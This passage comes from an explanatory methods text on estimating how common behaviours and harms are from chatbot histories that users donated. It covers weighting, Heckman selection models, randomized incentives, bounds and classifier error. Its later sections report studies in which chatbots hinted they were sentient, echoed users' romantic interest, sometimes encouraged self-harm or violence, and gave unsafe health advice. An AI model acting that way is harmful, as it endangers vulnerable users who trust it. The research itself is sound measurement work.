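A researcher with donated chat histories could use these weights to check how much an estimate for people over 65 depends on older donors. If most of the weight falls on donors in their thirties, the estimate is mainly an extrapolation from younger users.

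### MRP with a few hundred donors

Most donation studies have between 50 and 1,500 donors, so their MRP models have to be simple. With 300 donors, a model could reasonably include age, sex, education and frequency of chatbot use, with few or no combinations of them. The Xbox results suggest that a few well-chosen traits can correct most of the bias. For a single national figure, a simple MRP model will often give about the same answer as raking. Its main benefits are steadier estimates for subgroups and less dependence on a few donors with large weights.

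Small samples also make it hard to know how much to pool. With four age groups, the model has only four rates for estimating how much age groups differ. Wang and colleagues used fast software that finds a single best value for this variation, which was reasonable with hundreds of thousands of respondents. With 300 donors, the same software may estimate the variation as zero, wrongly making all age groups identical. A fully Bayesian model, which averages over many plausible values, is safer, but its results will depend more on the researcher's prior assumptions.

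Pooling can make estimates less accurate for groups that are both small and unusual. Suppose that 12 of the 300 donors are 65 or over, that 10% of users their age discuss their mental health with a chatbot, and that the overall rate is 30%. With the same variances as before, the older donors' own rate gets 36% of the weight and the overall rate gets the rest, so the estimate for this group will average about 23%, more than twice the true rate.

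The solution is to give the model a better starting point, as Wang and colleagues did with each state's past vote. A researcher could include Pew's survey estimate of the share of each age group that uses chatbots for emotional support. The model would then pull the older donors' rate towards the rate in other low-use groups instead of the overall rate.

Pooling doesn't correct non-ignorable selection either. If people who discuss their mental health are twice as likely to donate in every cell, and 30% of donors discuss it, the model would pull the estimate for every small cell towards 30%, although the true rate would be about 18%.

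## What if donating depends on the behaviour being measured?

Weights built from background traits can't correct for non-ignorable selection, because they give the same weight to everyone with the same traits. Suppose that 1,000 chatbot users share the same age, sex and education, and 30 of them donate their histories. Twelve of the 30 discuss their mental health with the chatbot. Each donor stands for about 33 people, so the 12 count as 400 and the estimate is 40%. But the true share among the 1,000 could be much higher or lower, because people who discuss their mental health with the chatbot may be less or more likely to donate than those who don't.

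| True share who discuss their mental health | Donation rate among them | Donation rate among the others | Files received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 3% | 12 and 18 |
| 10% | 12% | 2% | 12 and 18 |
| 80% | 1.5% | 9% | 12 and 18 |

Dividing the group further helps only if the new trait explains why some people donate more readily. The researcher needs either information or an assumption about the people who refused to choose between the three possibilities. Strong assumptions give a single figure, and weaker ones give a range.

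### Heckman's selection model

A selection model describes who donates and what the outcome is at the same time, and lets the two be correlated. The economist James Heckman published the best-known version in 1979. It has two equations:

*willingness to donate = Zγ + u*

*outcome = Xβ + ε*

A person donates if their willingness is above zero, and the researcher sees the outcome only for donors. *Z* and *X* are measured traits such as age, and *γ* and *β* are their effects. The terms *u* and *ε* cover everything else, such as how private someone is. The model assumes *u* and *ε* follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation *ρ*. If *ρ* is zero, selection is ignorable. If *ρ* is positive, people who are more willing to donate than their measured traits predict also tend to have higher outcomes than those traits predict.

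Among donors with given traits, the average outcome is then

*Xβ + ρσ × λ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of *ε*. The correction term *λ*, known as the inverse Mills ratio, is the height of the bell curve at *Zγ* divided by the person's chance of donating. It measures how much more willing donors are, on average, than their traits predict. For someone with a 90% chance of donating, *λ* is about 0.2, because nearly everyone like them donates. For someone with a 10% chance, it is about 1.75, because only unusually willing people with those traits donate.

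The researcher estimates the model in three steps.

1. Fit the first equation to everyone who received the request, donors and non-donors alike, to get each person's chance of donating.
2. Calculate *λ* for each donor.
3. Fit the outcome equation to the donors with *λ* as an extra variable. Its coefficient estimates *ρσ*, and the rest of the equation estimates what the outcome would be if everyone donated.

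Econometricians also call this a type II tobit model. Inverse probability weighting can start from the same first step, but it uses the estimated chances of donating only to reweight the donors, which amounts to assuming that *ρ* is zero.

### Why one variable has to stay out of the outcome equation

Suppose a researcher asks chatbot users for their logs and offers a randomly chosen half of them a bonus. Without the bonus, 10% donate, and they average 13.5 hours of use a week. With it, 30% donate, and they average 12.3 hours. Because the offer was random, the two halves should have the same true average. The donors' averages differ because the bonus drew in less willing people, who use chatbots less.

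The correction term *λ* is 1.75 without the bonus and 1.16 with it. Dividing the gap in hours by the gap in *λ* gives an estimate of 2 for *ρσ*. Subtracting 2 × 1.75 from 13.5, or 2 × 1.16 from 12.3, gives an estimate of 10 hours for all users.

Now suppose there is no bonus, but 30% of users under 45 donate and average 12.3 hours, while 10% of older users donate and average 13.5. Selection could explain the gap, but older people might also use chatbots more. The researcher has two averages and three unknowns (the baseline, the effect of age, and *ρσ*). A variable like the bonus, which affects donating but not the outcome, removes one of the unknowns. Keeping such a variable out of the outcome equation is an *exclusion restriction*. In *Randomized Response Instruments*, the political scientist Michael Bailey (2024) argues that selection models generally need such a variable, and that the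 best way to get one is by random assignment.

Software will usually produce an estimate even without an exclusion restriction. The correction term is a curved function of a person's traits, while the outcome equation is linear in those traits, so the software can separate the two by the curvature alone. The result then depends entirely on the assumption of a normal distribution, and the curvature can be very slight. In a study of birdwatchers, Cameron and Kolstoe's *Using Auxiliary Population Samples for Sample-Selection Correction* reports a correlation of −0.9955 between the correction term and the score it was calculated from.

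Even with a random bonus, the estimate depends on the assumed relationship between willingness to donate and hours of use, because 70% of the people offered the bonus still refused. If hours of use fell in a straight line from the most willing person to the least willing, the same two averages would give about 8 hours for all users instead of 10.

### When nobody knows who refused

Studies that recruit through advertisements have no list of people who declined, so they can't carry out the first step. Cameron and Kolstoe faced this problem with eBird, a project in which birdwatchers log their sightings. They asked 4,161 members of a general US survey panel how involved they were with eBird, on a six-level scale from never having heard of it to reporting virtually every sighting. They fitted the selection equation to those answers and applied it to 1,081 eBird members who answered a separate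 survey.

The eBird members had said how far they would travel for an ordinary one-day birding trip, and Cameron and Kolstoe corrected their answers in two ways. The Heckman-style correction raised the distances, because members who were more involved than their traits predicted seemed to travel less far. The other method let the effect of every trait vary with a person's predicted involvement, and it lowered the distances. The second result is more plausible, since eBird members are presumably keener than other birdwatchers, but nobody knows the true figure.

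This approach would be hard to copy for donated chat histories. About 12% of the general panel belonged to eBird, so it included hundreds of members. If 500 people out of millions of chatbot users donated their histories, a general survey would include almost none of them. The researcher could model who uses chatbots heavily, but not who donates.

### Random offers and yes-or-no behaviours

*Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) uses random offers to correct estimates based on yes-or-no answers. Suppose a researcher asks 2,000 people for their chat histories and offers a random half of them a bonus. In the group that isn't offered a bonus, 130 people donate, and 50 of them discuss their mental health in their chats. In the group that is, 300 people donate, and 100 of them discuss it. The share of donors who discuss their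 mental health falls from 38% to 33% as the donation rate rises from 13% to 30%. The people who donate only when offered a bonus are less likely to discuss it, so the true share among all 2,000 is probably lower than either figure.

To say how much lower, the researcher has to assume that the bonus raised the odds of donating by the same factor for people with and without the behaviour. The researcher can then work out the effect the bonus must have had for each possible true share.

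| Assumed true share | Effect of the bonus on the odds, people who discuss their mental health | Effect on the odds, others |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | × 4.0 | × 3.0 |
| 20% | × 3.0 | × 3.0 |
| 30% | × 2.5 | × 3.1 |

If the true share is 20%, each half of the sample contains 200 people who discuss their mental health. In the half without a bonus, 50 of them donated (odds of 1 to 3), and in the half with one, 100 did (odds of 1 to 1), so the bonus tripled the odds. Among the other 800 people in each half, 80 donated without a bonus (1 to 9) and 200 donated with one (1 to 3), so their odds also tripled. The bonus multiplies both groups' odds by the same factor only if the true share is 20%.

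The researcher can then weight each donor by one over their chance of donating, allowing that chance to depend on the behaviour. In this example the weights are 4 and 10 without the bonus and 2 and 4 with it, and each half of the sample then gives an estimate of 200 people in 1,000. Bailey combines such weights with a model that predicts the answers of people who didn't respond. The resulting estimate is doubly robust, as long as the assumption about the offer holds.

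Without that assumption, a true share of 30% fits the same data if the bonus multiplied the odds by 2.5 for one group and 3.1 for the other, which could easily happen if people with sensitive histories cared slightly less about money. Donors' data can't rule this out. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a blog post about Bailey's earlier work, describes a similar example from the statistician Sharon Lohr, in which three models of response fit the same data perfectly. It also quotes Shiro Kuriwaki's warning that randomised offers help, "but no leverage comes for free".

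The method allows the offer's effect to vary with measured traits. If a bonus matters more to poorer people, and poorer people more often use a chatbot in place of a therapist, the researcher can avoid the resulting bias by measuring income.

Donated histories suit this method better than opinion polls in one respect. People had these conversations before they were offered the bonus, so it can't have changed what they typed, though it could affect what they delete before exporting. With web tracking, the bonus might change how people behave afterwards.

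Studies can encourage participation with money or a choice of task. *The New York Times* and Siena College promised $30 to a random selection of Wisconsin adults for answering a 2022 poll. Bailey has proposed asking some respondents to discuss politics while letting others choose sport instead. A donation study could ask half its participants for their files and let the other half choose between donating and filling in a second questionnaire. The wording of the invitation can vary too, as long as it is neutral about the behaviour. An invitation that mentions mental health could draw in the people the study wants to count, and the model's estimates would wrongly imply that they had been reluctant before.

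The method also needs a lot of people. In the example, the gap between 38% and 33% is about as large as its standard error, so a study of that size couldn't distinguish it from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researcher would need to invite about 7,700 people with the bonus and the same number without, and most donation studies are far smaller than that.

Bailey applied the method to a 2019 survey of US adults. The results suggested that conventional weighting exaggerated how many people vote, and the method's estimate of support for Donald Trump in the Midwest was 10 percentage points higher than the conventional one. These differences could come from non-ignorable selection or from an offer that affected different voters differently, so Bailey advises researchers to report both sets of estimates and the assumptions behind them. If selection is ignorable, conventional weighting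 is better because it is more precise.

### A correction in a study of AI companions

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, applied Heckman's model to donated chatbot conversations. The paper is a revised version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, the Character.AI study described earlier. Of 2,836 people who signed up through Prolific, 1,417 qualified because they had used the service for over a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots. The survey paid $4, and 1,131 people completed it. Participants could earn another $20 by installing a browser extension and uploading their conversations, and 237 (21%) did.

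Because everyone had answered the survey, Zhang and colleagues could compare donors with non-donors on more than age and gender. They fitted a logistic regression with ten predictors, five of which were clearly associated with donating.

| Predictor | Change in the odds of donating | In the Heckman selection equation? |
|---|---|---|
| Being single | +49% | Yes |
| Willingness to confide in chatbots (per unit) | +46% | No |
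| Time since joining Character.AI (per unit) | +28% | Yes |
| Well-being (per unit) | −17% | No |
| Intensity of use (per unit) | −43% | No |

The paper contradicts itself on how intensity of use relates to donating. The table gives a coefficient of −0.57, and its caption explains that heavier users were less likely to donate, but the text below describes donors as having "higher interaction intensity". The supplement to the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), has the same contradiction. The text is probably wrong, since it cites the table as evidence.

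The well-being result is unusual because well-being is also the outcome Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain. Even among people alike in the other nine respects, those who felt worse were more likely to donate. Researchers can usually only suspect non-ignorable selection, but here they could see it in the data.

The Heckman correction makes little use of this information. Its selection equation includes only time since joining, gender, age and relationship status, and omits intensity and willingness to confide, which strongly predicted donating. The main analysis of well-being uses the same four traits in its outcome equation, so the correction relies on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed. Two other analyses leave time since joining out of the outcome equation, but it only weakly predicted donating in the selection equation, and long-time users may well have different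 conversations from newcomers.

The estimates are therefore imprecise. In the analysis of all 1,131 survey respondents, the 95% confidence interval for baseline well-being runs from 4.3 to 4.8. In the analysis of donated logs, it runs from 0.6 to 6.7, about 12 times as wide. The smaller sample alone would roughly double the width. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from the correction term, which is hard to estimate separately from the baseline.

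People whose logs contained a larger share of companionship conversations still reported lower well-being, as in the survey. But more intensive use was associated with higher well-being in the full survey and had no clear link with it in the logs analysis. Zhang and colleagues could check whether selection caused this difference by running the survey-only analysis on the 237 donors. If the link also disappeared there, selection would be the likely cause.

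Weighting would arguably have been safer in this study. The survey recorded intensity, willingness to confide and well-being for both donors and non-donors, so weights could have used all three. Weighting assumes that, given these variables, donating is unrelated to the behaviour being measured, but assuming a normal distribution without an exclusion restriction is hardly weaker. Offering a random half of participants $10 and the rest $30 would have supplied the missing variable, one that affects donation but not behaviour, at about the same cost per donor.

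The correction also adjusts only for which of the people who completed the survey chose to donate. It can't adjust for differences between Prolific members and other Character.AI users, or for what donors left out, since they could choose which conversations to share and redact sensitive parts.

### Using reluctant participants as a guide to refusers

Some selection models need no data on individual people who refused. They assume that willingness varies gradually, so that the least willing participants resemble the people who didn't take part. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris, 2026) extends such a method from yes-or-no answers to scales, such as one ranging from "very satisfied" to "not satisfied at all".

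Lafférs and colleagues used the 2024 American National Election Study, which has about 3,000 respondents. Participants rated the interview on a seven-point scale. The model treats a low rating as a sign of reluctance, and refusing the survey as an eighth level beyond the worst rating. If people who disliked the interview answered a question differently from people who enjoyed it, the model extrapolates that difference to the people who refused. It requires the share of people who refused, which they set at 65%, but not an exclusion restriction.

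| Question | Selection correlation | Share giving an answer, survey weights | Same share, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly or not at all satisfied with life | 0.47 | 11% | 31% |
| Religion not at all important | 0.26 | 20% | 30% |
| Unemployment much worse | 0.19 | 13% | 22% |
| National economy much worse | 0.14 | 40% | 47% |
| Strongest opposition to the death penalty | 0.03 | 20% | 20% |

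The correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero for trust in the media, confidence in vote counting, the importance of abortion and the death penalty. So the correction changed the estimates for a few attitudes a lot and for others hardly at all, even though the same people had answered every question.

The largest correction is also the most doubtful. Someone who is unhappy with life may give low ratings to everything, including an interview, so the correlation of 0.47 may partly reflect mood or how people tend to use rating scales. The model would then wrongly apply it to people who refused because they were busy. No benchmark for life satisfaction exists to settle this. Lafférs and colleagues present the result to illustrate sensitivity, not as a new estimate, though they cite earlier research in which people who are hard to reach also differ in their well-being.

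A donation study could measure reluctance by the number of reminders a donor needed or the days they took to upload the file. Delay could also reflect poor technical skills, so it would be a rough measure. The model would also have to extrapolate to more of the population, nearly nine tenths if 12% donate, compared with about two thirds when 35% respond. Lafférs and colleagues caution that the results depend more on the model's assumed shape when few people respond.

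### How strong would the selection have to be?

A *sensitivity analysis* shows how the result changes as the assumed selection gets stronger, so readers can judge how strong the selection would have to be for the conclusion to fail. It doesn't estimate how strong the selection actually is.

The simplest version uses the relative donation rate. Suppose that 20% of donors discuss their mental health with a chatbot, and a health agency would act if the true share were above 10%. By the formula given earlier, a true share of 10% would appear as 20% among donors if people with the behaviour were 2.25 times as likely to donate as people without it. The agency then has to decide whether a relative donation rate that high is plausible.

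The Character.AI study offers a rough comparison. Each extra unit of willingness to confide raised the odds of donating by 46%, so people two units apart would differ by a factor of about 2.1 in their odds of donating and a little less than 2 in their probability. A relative donation rate of 2.25 would therefore be high but not absurd, and the agency shouldn't assume that the true share is above 10%. If the donors' share had been 50%, a true share of 10% would require a relative donation rate of 9, which is much harder to believe.

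Arletti and colleagues point to a second group of methods, developed by statisticians including Roderick Little, Rebecca Andridge and Brady West. Their *proxy pattern-mixture* model uses the background traits to suggest how large the hidden selection might be. The researcher first uses the donors' data to find the combination of traits that best predicts the outcome, called the proxy. The researcher then compares the donors' average proxy with the population's. The estimated bias, in standard deviations of the outcome, is

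*d × [φ + (1 − φ) r] ÷ [φr + (1 − φ)]*

Here *d* is the gap between the donors' average proxy and the population's, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the outcome among donors. The researcher chooses *φ* between 0 and 1. When *φ* is 0, donating depends only on the proxy, so selection is ignorable. When *φ* is 1, donating depends only on the outcome.

Suppose donors average 12 hours of chatbot use a week, with a standard deviation of 4 hours, and their average proxy value is 0.3 standard deviations above the population's. The table gives the corrected average.

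| Correlation between proxy and outcome | *φ* = 0 | *φ* = 0.5 | *φ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.0 hours | 10.8 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 0.4 | 11.5 hours | 10.8 hours | 9.0 hours |
| 0.1 | 11.9 hours | 10.8 hours | 0 hours |

When the recorded traits predict chatbot use well, the estimate is about 11 hours whatever the researcher assumes, but when they predict it badly, the range of estimates is too wide to be useful. Demographic traits explain little of people's AI use, so a study that records only those would probably fall near the bottom of the table. A study that also asks how often people use chatbots would do better.

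The method cannot detect bias when the donors match the population on the proxy, because *d* is then zero and so is the estimated bias, for every value of *φ*. The sign of *d* also fixes the direction of the estimated bias. If young people donate more often but heavy users of every age donate less often, the method would estimate that the donors' average is too high when it may be too low. Arletti and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andridge that used the method to explain the errors in two large vaccination surveys. There, the people missing from the surveys probably did differ in the direction their traits suggested.

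### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski proposed reporting the full range of true values that the data allow before making any assumption about the people who are missing. Suppose a study invites 1,000 people, 12% of them donate their data, and 20% of those donors discuss their mental health with a chatbot. If the files are complete and the labels are right, 24 of the people invited do this and 96 don't. The other 880 are unknown. If none of them does, the true share among everyone invited is 2.4%, and if all of them do, it is 90.4%.

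The bounds are just as wide for the Character.AI study. Of the 237 donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. The share among all 1,131 survey respondents could therefore be between 19% and 99%. If a study recruits 1,000 donors by advertising to 260 million adults, the bounds are practically 0% and 100%.

Each added assumption narrows the range. The table continues the example in which 12% donate and 20% of them have the behaviour.

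| Assumption | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 90.4% |
| 29% agreed to donate, and those who didn't finish resemble those who did | 5.8% | 76.8% |
| People with the behaviour are between a third as likely and three times as likely to donate | 7.7% | 42.9% |
| They are between half as likely and twice as likely | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| They are at least as likely, and at most twice as likely | 11.1% | 20% |
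| They are equally likely | 20% | 20% |

The second row uses the proportions from the Dutch study of older adults' phone activity. Its assumption is fairly plausible, since people who agree but don't donate mostly report technical problems. But the assumption helps little because most people in that study refused at the start.

Knowing the direction of selection would help much more, but the evidence is mixed for conversations about mental health. In the Character.AI study, willingness to confide and heavy use had opposite associations with donating, and many people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings probably have both traits.

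Survey answers can sometimes raise the lower bound. Suppose a probability survey of the same population finds that 12% say they have discussed their mental health with a chatbot. If people sometimes hide this behaviour but rarely invent it, the true share is at least about 12%. Combining this lower bound with the fourth row gives a range of 12% to 33%. This is much wider than the margin of error a donation study would normally report, but unlike that margin, it allows for the people who refused to donate.

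## Can volunteered data show how common harms are?

Suppose the health agency wants to know how many people chatbots have harmed, for example by feeding a delusion or giving dangerous medical advice. This is harder than estimating how many people discuss their mental health. Serious harms are probably rare and fall on a small number of people, so a study of a few hundred donors may include no one who was harmed. Even if it includes some, harmless conversations mislabelled as harmful may outnumber the real cases.

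People also have strong reasons both to share such conversations and to hide them. Someone who spent weeks believing that a chatbot was conscious might be too ashamed to donate, or might want to warn others. In the Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues, people with low well-being tended to donate more often and heavy users less often, and someone harmed by a chatbot could easily have both traits.

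Chat histories also tend to contain signs of harm rather than the harm itself. A researcher can find a message about suicide or a reply that a doctor would consider unsafe, but the file rarely shows what the person did next.

### When selection and mislabelling combine

Donation studies collect too many conversations for anyone to read, so researchers usually have a language model, called a classifier, label them. Suppose a chatbot has encouraged a delusion in 0.5% of its users, and these users are three times as likely to donate as others. Suppose also that the classifier detects 90% of the affected donors and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The table shows the result for 10,000 donors, and what it would be if affected users were equally likely or a third as likely to donate.

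| | Three times as likely | Equally likely | A third as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected donors | 149 | 50 | 17 |
| Affected donors the classifier flags | 134 | 45 | 15 |
| Other donors it flags by mistake | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Observed rate | 2.32% | 1.45% | 1.15% |

In the first column, the observed rate is nearly five times the true rate. In the last column, two thirds of the affected people who should be in the data are missing, but the observed rate is still more than twice the true rate. A researcher with a correct benchmark of 0.5% would conclude that affected people were more likely than others to donate, and would give them less weight.

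A researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can remove its part of the error:

*affected share of donors = (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)*

For the first column, the formula gives (2.32% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 1.48%. That is the correct share of donors, but it is still three times the share of users because the formula does not correct for selection.

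The researcher also has to know the false alarm rate very accurately. If the true rate were 1.2% and the researcher assumed 1%, the estimate for the last column would be 0.39% instead of 0.17%. Measuring a false alarm rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points would require checking about 9,500 unaffected cases by hand.

Reading every flagged case is often easier. In the first column, the researcher would check 232 donors, which would remove the false alarms and leave an estimate of 1.34%. The classifier's misses and the selection bias would still affect the estimate.

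As with AI use on Prolific, classifier mistakes add up over a long history. If the classifier wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand, an unaffected donor with 105 conversations has about a 10% chance of being counted as affected.

### What it means to find no cases

Suppose a researcher searched the histories of the 767 people who donated before *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* and found no sign of a particular harm. If a share *p* of donors like these had experienced it, the chance of finding no cases would be (1 − *p*)^767. That chance is 5% when *p* is 0.39%, so a rate of nearly 0.4% is still compatible with the data. Dividing 3 by the number of donors gives approximately the same limit.

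The upper limit on the harm rate applies only to people who donate. If affected people are a third as likely to donate as others, finding no cases among donors is compatible with a harm rate of up to 1.2% among the users the donors came from.

A few cases would be little more useful than none for estimating how common a harm is. Three cases among 767 donors would give a rate of 0.4%, with a 95% range from about 0.08% to 1.1%. If a harm affects 0.15% of users, even a random sample of 767 would include no cases about a third of the time. Estimating that rate to within a third of its value would take about 36 cases, or about 24,000 donors, nearly 20 times as many as in the four-country study of ChatGPT use described earlier.

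### Depression symptoms in donated ChatGPT histories

Comparing groups of donors is more promising than counting rare cases. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The donors came from Prolific and met the same requirements as the 767 above, including weekly use of ChatGPT. The two papers also share four authors, so the donors are probably almost all the same people, who made up only 27% of those eligible.

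Donors also filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey of depression symptoms over the past two weeks. A score of 10 or more means at least moderate symptoms, though it is not a diagnosis. A language model labelled the topic of each conversation. The researchers calculated the share of each donor's conversations on a topic and averaged these shares, so that heavy users didn't count for more than other donors.

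| Average share of a donor's conversations | 195 donors scoring 10 or more | 571 other donors |
|---|---|---|
| About mental health | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| About problems with other people | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| About loneliness or isolation | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Between 11 pm and 5 am | 14.2% | 9.7% |

Adjusting for age, gender and other differences reduced the gap in mental health conversations from 2.6 to 2.1 percentage points. The gap was slightly larger, at 6.5% against 3.2%, in the 90 days before the survey, a period closer than the full history to the two weeks the questionnaire covers. ChatGPT recommended seeing a professional about equally often in both groups, in 16.9% and 16.0% of the health and mental health exchanges that the researchers labelled.

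Sehgal and colleagues didn't validate the labels. If the model made mistakes equally often in both groups, the true gap would be larger than the one they found, because random errors make groups look more alike. But the model might be more likely to label a conversation "mental health" if it sounds gloomy, which would exaggerate the gap.

How selection affects the gap depends on whether the topic makes both groups equally reluctant to donate. Suppose 20% of users with symptoms and 10% of other users discuss their mental health with ChatGPT. The table shows what the makeup of the donors would be if some of the people who do this were half as likely to donate.

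| Who is half as likely to donate | Donors with symptoms who discuss it | Other donors who discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 10% |
| Everyone who discusses it | 11% | 5% |
| Only people with symptoms who discuss it | 11% | 10% |

In the second row, both shares are far too low, but donors with symptoms are still about twice as likely to discuss their mental health. In the third row, the difference almost disappears. Depression may make people more or less willing to donate, but this alone wouldn't distort the comparison. The comparison is distorted only if the topic affects donating differently in the two groups. That could happen, since a depressed person's conversations may be more painful to share.

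The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that weekly users with depression symptoms bring more of these problems to ChatGPT. It can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse. It also can't show how common depression is among ChatGPT users, because the 25% who scored 10 or more come from a sample of people who do paid studies and handed over their histories.

The researchers couldn't have got that figure from the transcripts without the questionnaire either. They trained a model to identify donors with symptoms from their language, and it did only modestly better than chance. It would rank a donor with symptoms above one without 59% of the time. At its standard setting, it flagged 49% of the donors with symptoms, and only 34% of the donors it flagged had symptoms. These figures imply that it flagged about 280 of the 766 donors, or 36%, while the true share with symptoms was 25%.

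### Companion chatbots

Donated transcripts from companion apps show behaviour that survey answers can miss. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with one. Among users who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one companionship conversation, as mentioned earlier.

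These percentages measure different things, since someone who mainly wants entertainment can still have one affectionate conversation. The 92.9% also seems doubtful. The paper reports that 47.8% of donors who didn't name companionship as their main use had such a conversation. Both figures can be right only if about 86% of the donors named companionship, which is very unlikely when 11.8% of all respondents did.

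The researchers also found "risky and dark roleplay" in 30.7% of the donated chat sessions. This isn't a rate of harm, because it is a share of sessions, not of users, and a violent scene may be harmless fiction. A study of two companion services shows that the choice of which role play to count can change a dataset drastically.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 US users of Replika or Character.AI on Prolific. Participants were paid $5 for the survey and another $15 if they shared their chats, which 167 (55%) did. That is far above the 21% in Zhang and colleagues' study, perhaps because the chats also served as proof that participants used the apps, though a screenshot could serve as proof instead.

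Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, reanalysed 553 of these transcripts. They removed those that were too short and those in which role play had no connection to the user's real identity, which left 145, including 98 of the 496 from Character.AI. They then estimated how likely the chatbot was to give each type of reply when a user expressed, for example, distress or a significant belief. The denominator for their results is therefore chatbot replies in about a quarter of the transcripts that people had chosen to share.

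Replika usually asked questions and offered warmth, while Character.AI's chatbots had no dominant way of responding. Chu and colleagues also analysed conversations from an experiment by Hwang and colleagues, in which participants talked to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The chatbot asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks went on. Dropout could explain some of this change, because 110 people took part in the first week and 84 in the last.

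The language model also missed most of the replies that matter for safety, in which a chatbot set a boundary, disagreed or referred the user to outside help. It detected only 29% to 34% of the replies of this kind that human readers identified, although it was right 85% to 92% of the time when it applied the label. These rates imply that there were roughly three times as many such replies as the model labelled. The raw labels would therefore overstate how often companion chatbots fail to push back.

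### People who say a chatbot harmed them

Researchers can also look for harmed people directly. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, which contained 391,562 messages. They advertised a survey, received referrals from journalists and obtained logs through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences.

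A language model applied 28 labels to these messages. It found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and claims or hints that the chatbot was sentient in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. The messages came from 19 people, all of whom had delusional conversations because the researchers had left out logs without signs of delusion. The percentages therefore can't show how many users develop delusions.

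They also can't show what sets harmful conversations apart, because the study has no comparison group. Chatbots restated what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages, but they may do so just as often with other users. Moore and colleagues caution that several of their labels also fit ordinary conversations.

People who volunteer for such a study may also differ from other harmed people. Someone who still believes a delusion has no reason to report harm. People who have recovered, or whose relatives noticed, are probably more likely to come forward, so the study may overrepresent cases that ended or became obvious.

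These logs show how a crisis develops, which is hard to learn from a survey. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. When the user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within the next three messages. The longer conversations don't prove that romantic messages kept people talking, since the most attached users would have both more romantic exchanges and longer conversations.

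Two researchers also read every message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. For violent thoughts, the paper's introduction and main chart report encouragement in a third of cases, but one sentence in the results gives 17%. The 17% is probably the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence, which was 16.7%.

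The checks on the other labels were less thorough. Human readers examined ten flagged messages and ten random ones for each label. If a classifier wrongly flagged 10% of messages, a random sample of ten would include no such mistakes about a third of the time.

One person like these 19, who exchanged about 20,600 messages each, can also change the rate for a whole study. Suppose 767 ordinary donors each sent a chatbot 500 messages, none of them delusional, and one more donor sent about 10,300, as these 19 people did on average, with 15.5% of them delusional. The rate across all donors would be 0.4% of messages, although only one donor in 768 was affected.

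### Dangerous health advice

Some harms come from what the chatbot writes, so the user may not know that anything went wrong. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, looked for unsafe advice in the chat histories of the 1,252 donors from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan described earlier. They found 15,555 health conversations from 754 people. A language model scored ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7 for safety, and the study counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or below.

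The share of high-risk cases depends enormously on the denominator. The first, second and last rows below follow from the figures for each country.

| Denominator | High-risk share |
|---|---|
| All 202,590 donated conversations | 1.7% |
| The 15,555 health conversations | 22% |
| Donors with health conversations | 52% to 62%, depending on the country |
| All 1,252 donors | about a third |

The shares of people affected are sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the labelling model wrongly flagged 2% of safe conversations, a donor with 20 safe conversations would have a one-in-three chance of counting as affected. One author read 128 flagged conversations and found a concrete problem in each. But a reader who knows that a conversation was flagged will usually find something wrong with it, and the check can't reveal dangerous replies that the model missed.

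How common harm appears to be also depends on how it is defined. Advice to fast may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave the model health information that donors had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points among the 5,657 conversations with such information. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe no longer did. Survey respondents could hardly have reported these cases, because they would have had to recognise the danger themselves.

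In all four countries, the high-risk share rose with each major model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The pattern also held among people who had used consecutive models, so differences between donors can't fully explain it. Adjusting for the type of question, in case users had asked newer models riskier questions, didn't change the order of the models.

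These rates don't generalize to the four countries, for the same reason as in the earlier study of these donors. They also don't show how many donors were harmed, because the scores measure how risky the advice was and nobody knows how many donors followed it.

### Surveys and company figures

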